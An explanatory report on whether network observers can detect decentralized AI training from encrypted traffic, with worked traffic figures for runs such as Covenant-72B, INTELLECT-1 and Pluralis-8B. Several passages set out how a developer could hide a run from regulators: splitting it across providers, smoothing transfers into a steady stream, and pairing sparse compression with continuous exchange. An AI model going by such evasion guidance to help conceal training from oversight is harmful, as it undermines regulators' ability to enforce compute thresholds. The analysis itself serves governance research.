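# Detecting decentralized AI training from network traffic, and what limits it

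## Decentralized training and what a network observer can see

In decentralized training, machines at many sites train one AI model together, exchanging intermediate results over ordinary internet links. Developers still train the largest models in a single data centre, or in a few connected by private fibre. Since about 2024, though, start-ups and volunteer networks have trained language models with billions of parameters over the public internet. Traffic from these runs crosses networks operated by internet providers, exchange points and cloud companies. Encryption keeps these operators from reading the traffic, but they can still see that two machines are exchanging data, how much and when. The question is whether they could infer from this that someone is training a model.

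### One training step

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training gradually adjusts them. In each step, a machine runs a batch of text through the model, compares the model's predictions of each next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual text, and computes the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error. These changes form the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. The machine shifts the weights a little in that direction and takes the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of steps at about 235,000 for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

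Training a large AI model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work among many. Each chip trains on its own share of the text, and the chips have to exchange results as they go. Otherwise, each would end up with its own badly trained model. In a conventional data centre, chips exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

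### Copies and slices

In data parallelism every participant holds a full copy of the model, a replica. Each of the R replicas computes a gradient from its own share of the data. The replicas average these gradients, and each applies the same average to its own copy:

θ(new) = θ − α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

Here θ stands for the weights, g₁ to g_R for the gradients and α for the step size. After the update, the copies are identical again, but every exchange carries a message the size of the model. Epoch AI calculates that for a model like DeepSeek v3, at 32 bits per number, one exchange over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would take about eight days, and the whole training about 5,000 years.

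Developers work around this by exchanging data less often and sending less each time. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each replica trains alone for up to several hundred steps (inner steps) before synchronising. It then sends the accumulated change in its weights, called the pseudo-gradient. Compressing the pseudo-gradient reduces the amount of data sent.

Pipeline parallelism instead splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers, called stages, and places each on a different machine. Each stage processes a batch and passes its intermediate results (activations) to the next. After the last stage, gradients travel back through the stages in reverse order. No machine needs enough memory for the whole model, which makes the method attractive to owners of consumer graphics cards. In *Agora* (2026), a system from the company Pluralis Research, each participant holds a single stage and no one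 ever has the full weights. Pipeline stages can't go half an hour without communicating, as replicas can, because a stage has nothing to compute until activations arrive from its neighbour.

*Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a since-expired draft by Huawei engineers for the Internet Engineering Task Force, compares these methods by their demands on the network. Data parallelism tolerates delays of several hundred milliseconds but moves a lot of data. Pipeline parallelism tolerates tens of milliseconds and moves less. Tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers, needs delays of tens of microseconds, in which light travels only a few kilometres through fibre. It is therefore of little use between distant sites, which leaves data and pipeline parallelism as the two main designs for a run over the internet. The draft describes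 machine learning traffic in general as "on-off", with a few large flows that start at the same moment.

### Distributed or decentralized

The terms are not yet settled. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of compute, and "decentralised" when a community provides the compute and no central entity coordinates. Its example of distributed training is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In another case, NVIDIA reports training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of single-site speed. The distinction is based on control and ownership, but it mostly matches a difference in the number and size of sites, since central coordinators tend to have a few large sites and communities many small ones.

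To someone watching a network, how the sites are linked matters more than who coordinates them. Large companies can connect their sites through unused optical fibre, so the traffic need never cross a public network. "Decentralized" here therefore means that ordinary internet links join the sites, whoever coordinates the work. Hardly any run would meet the stricter definition. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralized when they wrote, and the largest run since then was still partly centralized. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could join that run, but a validator scored the contributions and chose which ones counted.

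Three runs illustrate the scale that developers had reached by late 2026. The last column uses the usual rule of thumb of six floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token. The participant count for Covenant-72B comes from Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*.

| Run | Method | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | copies | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 nodes with 112 H100 GPUs | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
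| Covenant-72B (2026) | copies | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 20 peers with 8 B200 GPUs each | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (2026), trained with Agora | slices | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |

Before Covenant-72B was complete, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. Decentralized runs were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

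The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that threshold may be a better benchmark than the frontier. Covenant-72B falls short of it by a factor of about 21, a gap that would close in roughly one year at the growth rate Epoch AI measured. At its peak throughput, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues warn against applying that project's numbers directly to AI, because protein simulation and model training are very different workloads. Still, if growth continues at anything like the present rate, a decentralized run seems likely to exceed the EU threshold within a few years at most.

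Some collective projects have no synchronisation to detect. From June to August 2026, the blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B ran an open competition that produced the model in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*. Participants each started from the current best version and trained separately, and whoever beat it supplied the next one. An observer there could expect to see little more than occasional uploads and downloads of whole models.

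### Why anyone wants to know

Rules like the European one work only if authorities learn of large training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says compute appeals to regulators partly because it is detectable, since training needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power. Yet the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and Ansari finds that none of them has an independent technical check on whether developers have disclosed every relevant run. Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, required reports from US cloud companies whose clusters exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Machines on home broadband fall below the networking threshold, however many there are.

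More recent proposals go beyond reporting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for US legislation that include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also calls for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety (quoted in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A government can block only a training run that it knows about. This is hardly a problem for runs by Anthropic or its competitors, but it is a problem when a group of strangers trains a model together and doesn't report it.

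People disagree about how worrying this is. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears for oversight are overstated because only around a dozen companies own data centres that could deliver the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, and each site would still be too big to hide. That seems right for frontier models trained across large sites. It applies much less to a run that is small by frontier standards but large by legal ones, and is spread over the ordinary internet. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that needs fewer exchanges between chips, could weaken the argument.

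Kryś and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately evade detection through what they call compute structuring, which means splitting one run into parallel workloads at different cloud providers, each too small to attract attention. They think monitoring data volumes and IP addresses might expose this, but only if the providers share information, and that developers could probably mask the pattern. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and claims that low-communication methods make a node's compute and bandwidth profile "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". If that were true of traffic in general, an observer could not detect training from it. The claim needs testing against actual traffic, because traffic with a low average bandwidth can still have a very distinctive rhythm.

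### What encryption leaves visible, and to whom

Encryption scrambles the content of a packet, the small unit in which the internet carries data, but leaves the addresses readable so the network can deliver it. An observer who carries the traffic can see the addresses at both ends and record the size, time and direction of every packet. From these records, the observer can calculate the volume and duration of the whole exchange.

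Storing all this for every packet takes a lot of space, so operators often keep flow records instead, with one line per connection. Ten minutes of upload at 60 megabits per second would produce a line with two addresses, a start time, a duration of 600 seconds, a volume of 4.5 gigabytes and a count of about three million packets. An observer couldn't tell from that line whether the upload was a pseudo-gradient, a film or a disk backup. They might be able to tell from a long series of lines showing the same partners exchanging the same volume at the same interval, day and night for weeks.

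Even the addresses in network traffic can mislead an observer. In Covenant-72B, each participant uploaded its pseudo-gradients to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and downloaded the others' from there, so participants did not need to connect to one another. A participant's internet provider would have seen a customer moving large files to and from a very common destination. A VPN or other tunnel hides the real destination altogether.

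An observer's position in the network determines how much of the pattern it can see. An access provider, the company that connects a home or an office, carries everything its customers send. But it may serve only one participant, in which case it can't see that twenty machines start sending at the same moment. The operator of a backbone or an exchange point, where networks hand traffic to each other, is more likely to see several participants. However, it sees only the traffic that crosses its equipment, mixed with far more unrelated traffic, and it often records only a sample of the packets.

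A cloud provider knows much more about its customers than their traffic. According to Ansari, providers already record chip type, hours of use, power draw and network bandwidth for billing and similar purposes. Classifiers that combine such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy on a dataset from an MIT computing cluster. Their accuracy falls when a developer spreads the training over several providers, and Ansari notes that researchers have not systematically tested them against deliberate disguise.

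A network observer gets the most complete view at the boundary of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the lines into and out of a building, records a timestamped digital fingerprint of all the traffic, and lets an inspector check later whether the operator's declared work accounts for it. The inspector needs the operator's consent, or the power to install the device without it, and must already know about the building, so the device cannot help find undeclared sites.

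### Three claims and four measures

Traffic observed from any of these places might support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that certain hosts exchange large amounts of data in a regular pattern. Flow records can show this directly, but on its own it is weak evidence of training, since scheduled backups and mirrored file archives also produce large, regular transfers.

To conclude that the exchange is model training, an observer has to rule out those alternatives. That requires either a feature of the traffic that backups lack or outside information, such as the fact that one of the addresses belongs to a server full of AI chips.

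It is even harder to show that the training exceeds a legal threshold. An observer would have to estimate total compute, which depends on the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The size of a synchronisation message depends on the number of parameters and on the compression, which an outside observer cannot see. Lidin and colleagues compressed their pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold, so each message from their 72-billion-parameter model was about as large as an uncompressed one from a model with half a billion parameters. Message size also does not depend on how much text a replica processed between exchanges.

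Four measures describe how well a detector supports such a claim. The detection rate is the share of training traffic that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other traffic that it wrongly flags. Researchers can measure both in a laboratory. The base rate depends on the network and is the share of all observed connections or hosts that take part in training. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which follows from the other three measures and is what an investigator with a list of alarms most needs to know. When the base rate is very low, even an excellent detector can have poor precision, because its small false-positive rate applies to an enormous number of connections unrelated to training.

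A detection rate for network traffic is hard to interpret without knowing what other traffic the test included and whether the rate applies to a few minutes, a connection or an entire run. The same problem arises with electricity use, where *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, on simulated data and with an operator who makes no attempt to hide. The study compares training with inference, the running of finished models, so the 1% rate doesn't show how often the method would mistake a weather simulation for training. The results also depend on the length of observation. An operator who varies the work per step to an extreme degree can hide the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still catches at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm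 rate of 0.1% per run.

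## Traffic of a run that synchronises rarely

### The baseline: an exchange after every step

Replicas that average their gradients after every step exchange more data than any other kind of run over the internet would. The usual procedure for the averaging is ring all-reduce. R machines form a circle, and each cuts its gradient into R pieces. In each of the first R − 1 turns, every machine passes one piece to the next machine, which adds its own numbers to it. Each machine then holds one piece of the finished sum, and in another R − 1 turns the finished pieces travel round the circle until everyone has all of them. If the gradient takes up V bytes, each machine sends

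2 × (R − 1) / R × V

bytes per step and receives the same amount. For two machines this comes to V, and for many it approaches 2V.

Camilli recorded such traffic packet by packet for *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino. Camilli trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on two and then four emulated machines inside a single server and captured the traffic with the standard tools tcpdump and Wireshark. The volume was proportional to the number of bits per parameter, and the communication overhead grew linearly with the number of machines. This fits the formula, since the ring as a whole carries 2(R − 1)V. The captures are good evidence of how much traffic this kind of training produces, but they don't show that an outsider could pick it out, because the emulated network carried nothing else and Camilli added marker packets to match the traffic to training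 events.

A run that exchanged gradients at every step would saturate an ordinary internet link almost constantly. The gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model at 32 bits per number is 40 gigabytes, which takes 320 seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. INTELLECT-1, which trained a model of this size, took about 23 seconds to compute a step. A participant would therefore spend more than 90% of its time on the exchange. An internet provider would easily notice this traffic, but no developer would choose to train this way.

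### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo makes the exchange rare. Covenant-72B used a variant called SparseLoCo, and its published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct a whole round.

At the start of a round, all replicas hold the same weights, θ. Each replica r then trains alone for H inner steps, ending with its own weights, θᵣ. In Covenant-72B, H was 30, and each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 12 million tokens per round. This training creates no traffic between participants, because the eight or more GPUs that hold a replica belong to the same participant. Participants downloaded the training text in the background ahead of time. At four bytes per token, the text for one round is less than 50 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the traffic that follows.

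The replica then computes its pseudo-gradient:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

The pseudo-gradient has one entry for each of the 72 billion parameters, or 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry. To compress it, the software divides the entries into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each. It rounds each of these to a 2-bit value and adds a 12-bit number for its position in the block. A block thus takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, which is the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. The replica saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next pseudo-gradient, so large changes are delayed but not lost.

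Participants then exchange files through Cloudflare's storage. Each uploads its compressed file, just under 2 gigabytes, and downloads the files the validator has selected, at most 20 per round. On average, 24.4 participants were submitting at any time, and the validator used the work of 16.9.

Finally, each replica applies the outer update:

θ(new) = θ − α × (average of the selected Δᵣ)

The organisers set α to 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 late in training. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes the original DiLoCo as adding momentum at this step, so earlier updates continue to influence the current one. Momentum affects the quality of the model but not the traffic, because every replica does the calculation locally. All replicas now hold identical weights again, and the next round begins.

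Each round of Covenant-72B had a fixed 20 minutes of computing. Everything else, including compression and the outer update, took 70 seconds on average, so participants spent 94.5% of their time computing. At this pace, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days. Because the computing time is fixed, participants with different hardware all stop computing at about the same moment, so an observer should see their uploads start close together.

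### Bursts, averages and duty cycles

Four formulas translate such a round into traffic. V is the size of one message in bytes, the link speed is in bits per second and the period is the time from one synchronisation to the next:

V = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

burst time = 8V / link speed

average rate = 8V / period

duty cycle = burst time / period

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, and each replica sends its pseudo-gradient at 8 bits per parameter every 40 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit per second. The message is 10 gigabytes and takes 80 seconds to send, so the average rate is 33 megabits per second and the duty cycle is 3.3%. An observer who looked only at the average would see a moderately busy connection and miss the repeating pattern visible minute by minute, in which the link is full for 80 seconds and then almost idle for 39 minutes.

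These figures count one message in one direction, and the real volume depends on how the replicas combine their messages. With ring all-reduce, each machine sends almost twice that amount. With shared storage, as in Covenant-72B, each participant uploads one message but downloads everyone else's.

For Covenant-72B, 896 bits per block of 4,096 parameters is 0.22 bits per parameter. The table compares Covenant-72B with the worked example and with INTELLECT-1, whose timings come from Lidin and colleagues. For the two real runs, the last column is the share of time not spent computing, which is an upper limit on the duty cycle.

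| | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Message | Period | Synchronisation | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 billion | 8 | 10 GB | 40 min | 80 s | 3.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 8 | 10 GB | 46 min | 8.3 min | 18% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 0.22 | 2 GB | 21 min | 70 s | 5.5% |

Each round, a contributor to Covenant-72B uploaded 2 gigabytes, an average of 12 megabits per second. The contributor also downloaded about 16 files from other contributors, 31 gigabytes in total, at an average of just under 200 megabits per second.

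The reported link speeds don't fit these volumes. Lidin and colleagues assume that no participant exceeds 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 143 seconds and the downloads more than eight minutes, yet the whole exchange took 70 seconds. If the figures are actually in megabytes, the upload takes 18 seconds and the downloads 63, which roughly matches the reported time if the two overlap a little. If compression was similar, this reading also fits an earlier 8-billion-parameter run with the same optimiser, in which 15 participants needed 12 seconds per exchange. Participants therefore probably had connections of roughly 1 gigabit per second up and 4 down. Those are data-centre connections, and a data centre is also where one would expect to find machines with eight B200 GPUs. A hosting company or its network supplier is therefore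 probably best placed to see a run like this, and a home broadband provider is much less likely to be.

### What makes the pattern unusual

Backups, mirrored archives and federated learning, in which phones or hospitals jointly train much smaller models, also produce periodic traffic. But a run like Covenant-72B has a less common combination of features.

The constant size of the messages is one way to tell this traffic from incremental backups, which vary with the amount of data that has changed since the last one. The software keeps exactly 64 entries per block and encodes each in 14 bits, so a participant's upload should be practically the same size in every round, whatever the model has learned. Constant size is less useful for ruling out full disk images or database snapshots, which can also stay the same size for weeks.

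The ratio of downloads to uploads also gives evidence of how participants exchange data. A participant that uploads one file and shortly afterwards downloads 16 of the same size is taking part in some kind of all-to-all exchange, and an observer could estimate the number of contributors from this ratio without seeing the others. In a ring, the ratio would be one to one and the same two neighbours would appear every time.

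Repetition helps the observer most. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, so on average each contributed to no more than about 1,300 rounds, or less than three weeks' worth. That is still a very large number of repetitions from which to establish a 21-minute period, even if individual rounds run late. An observer who sees several participants can also check whether their uploads begin together, which unrelated backups would be unlikely to do.

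Nobody needed traffic analysis to find Covenant-72B, because its organisers coordinated it on a public blockchain. A private group could use the same software and storage service without announcing anything. All of these traffic features also result from one way of organising the exchange, and developers have since found other ways that waste less time.

### Spreading the exchange over time

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but the link still has to carry the whole model's pseudo-gradient at once while the machines wait. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025, synchronises the model one fragment at a time. It also lets replicas continue training while a fragment is in transit, and sends 4 bits per parameter.

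With two fragments and 100 inner steps, for example, the replicas exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. The replicas still exchange each fragment every 100 steps, so the total volume stays the same, but the peak is lower because it is proportional to fragment size. For a model with 108 layers and three layers per fragment, each exchange carries about one thirty-sixth of the model.

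In the worked example above, suppose the 40-minute period contains 100 inner steps of 24 seconds each and the developer divides the model into 20 fragments. Each replica now sends half a gigabyte every two minutes instead of 10 gigabytes every 40 minutes. On the same link, each burst lasts four seconds. The average rate is still 33 megabits per second and the duty cycle 3.3%. A detector that looks for one huge transfer would miss this, but one that looks for periodicity might do better than before, because there are now 30 bursts an hour.

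When communication overlaps with training, a developer could hide the rhythm of the transfers with little effect on training speed. If a fragment may arrive five steps late, the replica has two minutes to exchange it, which is exactly the time until the next fragment is due. The developer could slow each transfer to fill those two minutes. Ignoring the time the averaged fragment needs to come back, the bursts would then merge into a steady stream of 33 megabits per second with no visible period. This would have to be deliberate, because ordinary transfer software sends data as fast as the link allows, and a developer who cares only about efficiency has no reason to slow it down.

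In a footnote, Douillard and colleagues mention an even smoother option where replicas would send a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters. They call this an extreme version and didn't build it.

Updates can arrive only so late before the model suffers. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that Streaming DiLoCo's developers recommend at most five steps of overlap for this reason. The paper also reports tests of five-step overlap without dividing the model into fragments, on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The paper suggests that the fragments may be what makes the delay tolerable. So a developer can't simply spread the original DiLoCo's one large message over the whole round. A steady stream requires enough fragments to fill the round in stretches of five steps or less, as in the example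 above.

A constant stream is also unusual, because few customers upload at exactly 33 megabits per second, day and night, for weeks. Security cameras and live video feeds come closest. An observer could still notice the stream, but would no longer have the feature that most clearly distinguished training traffic from video traffic.

### Removing the common clock

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to keep the same pace, so a single slow or broken machine delays all the others. Google's next design, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026), removes this requirement. Its replicas, called learners, train at their own speed and never wait for one another. A central program, the synchroniser, collects fragments from the learners, combines them and sends back the result.

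The standard configuration has 24 fragments and synchronises each one every 24 steps, so a fragment is due at every step. Each exchange may take up to two steps. This removes DiLoCo's long gaps in traffic, and an observer would see moderate traffic all the time.

The developers evened out the traffic to reduce the bandwidth they needed. Cutting the model along its layers, as Streaming DiLoCo does, gave what they call "quite bursty" communication, since some steps had nothing to send. Cutting it into smaller units gave a message at every step, but the messages varied greatly in size. They settled on sorting the units by size and putting each in turn into the emptiest fragment. On a 2-billion-parameter model, all three methods gave similar benchmark results. Smoothing the traffic therefore seems to have almost no effect on model quality, which is a problem for detection methods that look for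 bursts.

Some regularity remains because the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, forms its own fragment, much larger than the rest. In a run with these settings, one message in every 24 would stand out. The developers tried splitting such large units, which would remove this difference in size, and found that it worked about as well, but they left it out because it complicated the software.

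In Covenant-72B, all participants stop computing together, but Decoupled DiLoCo has no common clock. In a test of Decoupled DiLoCo on two generations of Google's chips, the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the developers artificially added another 10% of variation. The learners' steps drift apart under these conditions, so an observer who watches several sites can infer little about the other learners from when one finishes a step.

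The learners' traffic doesn't drift apart to the same extent, because the synchroniser sets the timing of their exchanges. It waits until at least one learner has reported progress, allows a short grace period for others, and then requests the same fragment from every learner that has reported. It then sends the updated fragment to all connected learners. An observer who can see traffic at several sites could look for these near-simultaneous requests and replies.

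Dropping the grace period would weaken this link, because the synchroniser would then usually handle one learner at a time. The developers tested this for reasons unrelated to secrecy, and at the small scale they used, 2 billion parameters, the resulting model was clearly worse. Its average score on image tasks was 25.7, compared with 37.0 with the grace period and 37.6 when the synchroniser waited for all eight learners. On text tasks, the scores were 51.4, 55.3 and 54.4 respectively.

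Google also ran the system across four regions of the United States, where eight learners trained a model with 12 billion parameters over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that training this way was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation, and that each exchange reliably fitted within the time of a single step. The learners were in Google's own data centres, so the traffic may never have crossed a public network. But Douillard says existing internet connections between data centres can achieve these link speeds, so other companies could do the same over links run by an outside operator.

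Decoupled DiLoCo's traffic is smooth but heavy. In Google's simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model spread over eight data centres, with steps of one second and 4 bits per parameter, the system needed 0.84 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Synchronising at every step would have needed 198 gigabits per second. But 0.84 is still about 70 times the average upload rate of a Covenant-72B participant, whose model was 14 times larger. Part of the gap is due to the short steps. Much of the rest is due to compression, because Google's method could not compress as far. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 barely affected the model, but going to 2 raised its error on unseen text by 32%. SparseLoCo gets down to 0.22 bits because it sends only the largest changes and saves the remainder for later. Combining this with a continuous exchange could produce a stream that is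 both smooth and small, and considerably harder to notice than the traffic of either method alone.

### Why message size says little about model size

An observer who has identified a synchronisation message might hope to calculate the size of the model from it. Rearranging the first formula gives

parameters = 8V / bits per parameter

The observer can measure V but has to guess the number of bits per parameter, and published methods differ so much that the answer is nearly meaningless. Here is what a single message of 1.97 gigabytes, the size of a Covenant-72B upload, would imply under different assumptions:

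| Assumed format | Implied model size |
|---|---|
| Whole model, 32 bits per parameter | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Whole model, 8 bits, as in INTELLECT-1 | 2 billion |
| Whole model, 4 bits | 3.9 billion |
| Whole model, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 72 billion |
| One of 24 equal fragments, 4 bits | 95 billion |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of almost 200. The error can even make the larger of two models appear smaller. Covenant-72B is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1, but its training run sent messages one fifth as large.

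Even when the optimiser is known, the size of a model's messages depends on how they are encoded. SparseLoCo uses 12 bits for the position of each value it sends. Lidin and colleagues calculate that about 7.4 bits would be enough in theory, but found that getting close to this took too much extra computation. A more efficient encoder could shrink the same model's messages by about a third.

The message size does give a rough lower limit on the model's parameter count. Hardly anyone would send pseudo-gradients at more than 32 bits per parameter, so a 1.97-gigabyte message points to a model with at least half a billion parameters, if the message is a pseudo-gradient with no padding. This limit is far too low to help a regulator interested in large models.

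A new participant's first download might be a better clue to the model's size. Someone who joins a run midway needs the current weights, and in Decoupled DiLoCo also the optimiser's internal state, for a total of three values per parameter. Replicas exchange pseudo-gradients thousands of times, so there is good reason to compress them, but a participant downloads the full weights only once, usually at 16 or 32 bits per parameter. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the weights alone are 144 gigabytes at 16 bits. If an observer caught this download, the uncertainty in the parameter count would fall from a factor of nearly 200 to perhaps six, depending on the precision and on whether the optimiser state was included. However, people download published models of this size every day, so the observer would first have to connect the download with the periodic traffic that follows it.

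### Why neither volume nor period gives total compute

Legal thresholds apply to total compute. For a run that synchronises rarely, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token becomes:

compute = 6 × parameters × rounds × replicas × inner steps per round × tokens per step and replica

An observer with a good view of the traffic could count the rounds and perhaps the replicas. The number of parameters is uncertain for the reasons above. The last two factors leave no trace in DiLoCo's traffic, because inner steps happen within a site and the pseudo-gradient is the same size whether it covers one step or 500. Decoupled DiLoCo reveals slightly more, since learners report their progress after every step. An observer might be able to count these small messages, but the number of tokens in each step would still be hidden.

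*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, puts Covenant-72B's batch at about 8 million tokens per inner step across a maximum of 20 replicas. A full round of 30 inner steps comes to 240 million tokens and about 10²⁰ FLOP. A second run could use the same model, compression and 20-minute window, but give each participant 168 GPUs instead of eight. The extra hardware could process batches 4.6 times as large and complete 4.6 times as many inner steps per round. Training might become somewhat less efficient per token, but each message would still be just under 2 gigabytes and leave every 21 minutes. After 80 days, the second run would have used 21 times as much compute as the real one, enough to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An observer who saw only the synchronisation traffic couldn't distinguish the two runs.

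The synchronisation period is no more helpful, because a longer period may mean a larger model, slower chips, more inner steps or just a different setting in a configuration file. Covenant-72B synchronised every 21 minutes because its organisers chose a 20-minute window. INTELLECT-1 synchronised every 46 minutes because 100 steps took 38 minutes on its hardware and the exchange took another eight. The 8-billion-parameter SparseLoCo run needed less than five minutes per round.

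To estimate compute, an observer would need to know the hardware at each site. Multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed and the duration of the run gives an upper limit, which for eight GPUs over 80 days is low enough to be informative. Traffic could show the duration and which sites appear to work together, but the chip counts would have to come from sales records, cloud providers or inspections.

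## Traffic of a run split into pipeline stages

A run split into pipeline stages sends traffic almost continuously, in messages much smaller than a pseudo-gradient. The replicas of Covenant-72B went quiet for 20 minutes at a time, which a run split this way can't do.

### One micro-batch through the pipeline

Suppose four machines, A to D, each hold a quarter of a model's layers. If A processed a whole batch of text before passing anything on, the other three would sit idle. Developers therefore split the batch into micro-batches, often a single text sequence each, and feed them in one after another.

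Machine A runs the first micro-batch through its layers and sends the activations to B. While B works on them, A starts on the second micro-batch. When D finishes the first micro-batch, it sends C a gradient with one entry for each activation it received, showing how the model's error would change if that activation changed. C uses this to compute the weight gradients for its own layers and a gradient for B's activations, which it sends to B, and so on back to A. Once all the micro-batches have gone forward and back, each machine updates its own weights.

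Only activations and their gradients cross the network. The weight gradients, which replicas have to share in some form, stay on the machine that computed them. In this textbook version, B exchanges data only with A and C. For every micro-batch, it receives one set of activations and one set of gradients and sends one of each, so it sends as much data as it receives. All the messages are the same size because developers normally cut training text into sequences of equal length.

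### How large each message is

For every token, a stage passes on a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden width. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic, give the size as:

message = sequences × tokens per sequence × hidden width × bytes per number

For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, with a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, the activations sent across a boundary take up 33.6 megabytes. The gradient sent back is the same size. A pipeline that processes one sequence per second needs about 268 megabits per second in each direction across each boundary. A machine in the middle of the pipeline has two boundaries, so it needs 537 megabits per second for uploads and the same for downloads, which few home connections can manage.

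Avesani and colleagues distinguish this payload from the traffic that appears on the network. Packet headers add a few percent, and a message's route can add much more, as it did in the Pluralis run described below.

The number of layers does not appear in the formula. A machine with ten layers sends messages of the same size as a machine with one, but less often, because it takes longer to compute them. Doubling the width doubles the message size but roughly quadruples the computation per layer. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law, after a simplified model in which communication grows with the square of the matrix size and computation with the cube. A larger model therefore produces less traffic per unit of compute. This makes pipelines over the internet more practical for large models than for small ones, but it is a disadvantage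 for an observer who mainly wants to find large runs.

### Sending a hundredth of the data

Activations are harder to compress than pseudo-gradients. A replica can save whatever the compression removed from a pseudo-gradient and send it later, but the next stage of a pipeline has to compute with the compressed activations immediately, and the errors build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested three standard methods on an eight-layer model: keeping only the largest values, rounding, and low-rank approximation. None of them trained the model successfully at 100-fold compression or, for rounding, at the closest it can get to that level.

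Their own method changes the model so that there is less to send. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which starts as the token's embedding. Ramasinghe and colleagues restrict the weights so that everything the layers add lies in one shared subspace with k dimensions, where k is far smaller than the hidden width d. It then takes only k numbers per token to describe the sum of these additions. The sender subtracts the part the receiver can look up for itself and multiplies the rest by a matrix U, with d rows and k columns, that every machine holds:

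C = (X − E) × U

Here X stands for the activations, E for the fixed part of the embeddings and C for the message. The receiver reverses the operation:

X = C × Uᵀ + E

The compression loses no information because the additions stay within the subspace. The same matrix compresses the gradients sent back. With k = 40 and d = 4,096, messages in both directions shrink about 100-fold.

Pluralis Research tested this compression on a model with 8 billion parameters split into 32 stages. The 64 GPUs were in four cloud regions across North America, Europe and Asia, and consecutive stages were never in the same region. Over links of 60 to 350 megabits per second, training ran as fast as it did inside a single region. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

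Pluralis also calls these models Protocol Models. It later used the method in the Pluralis-8B run. The table shows the formula's result for that run and for the worked example, for one message in one direction.

| Case | Tokens × numbers per token × bytes | Message | At one sequence per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 | 33.6 MB | 268 Mbit/s |
| Worked example, compressed | 4,096 × 40 × 2 | 0.33 MB | 2.6 Mbit/s |
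| Pluralis-8B without compression | 4,096 × 5,120 × 4 | 83.9 MB | 671 Mbit/s |
| Pluralis-8B as trained | 4,096 × 51 × 4 | 0.84 MB | 6.7 Mbit/s |

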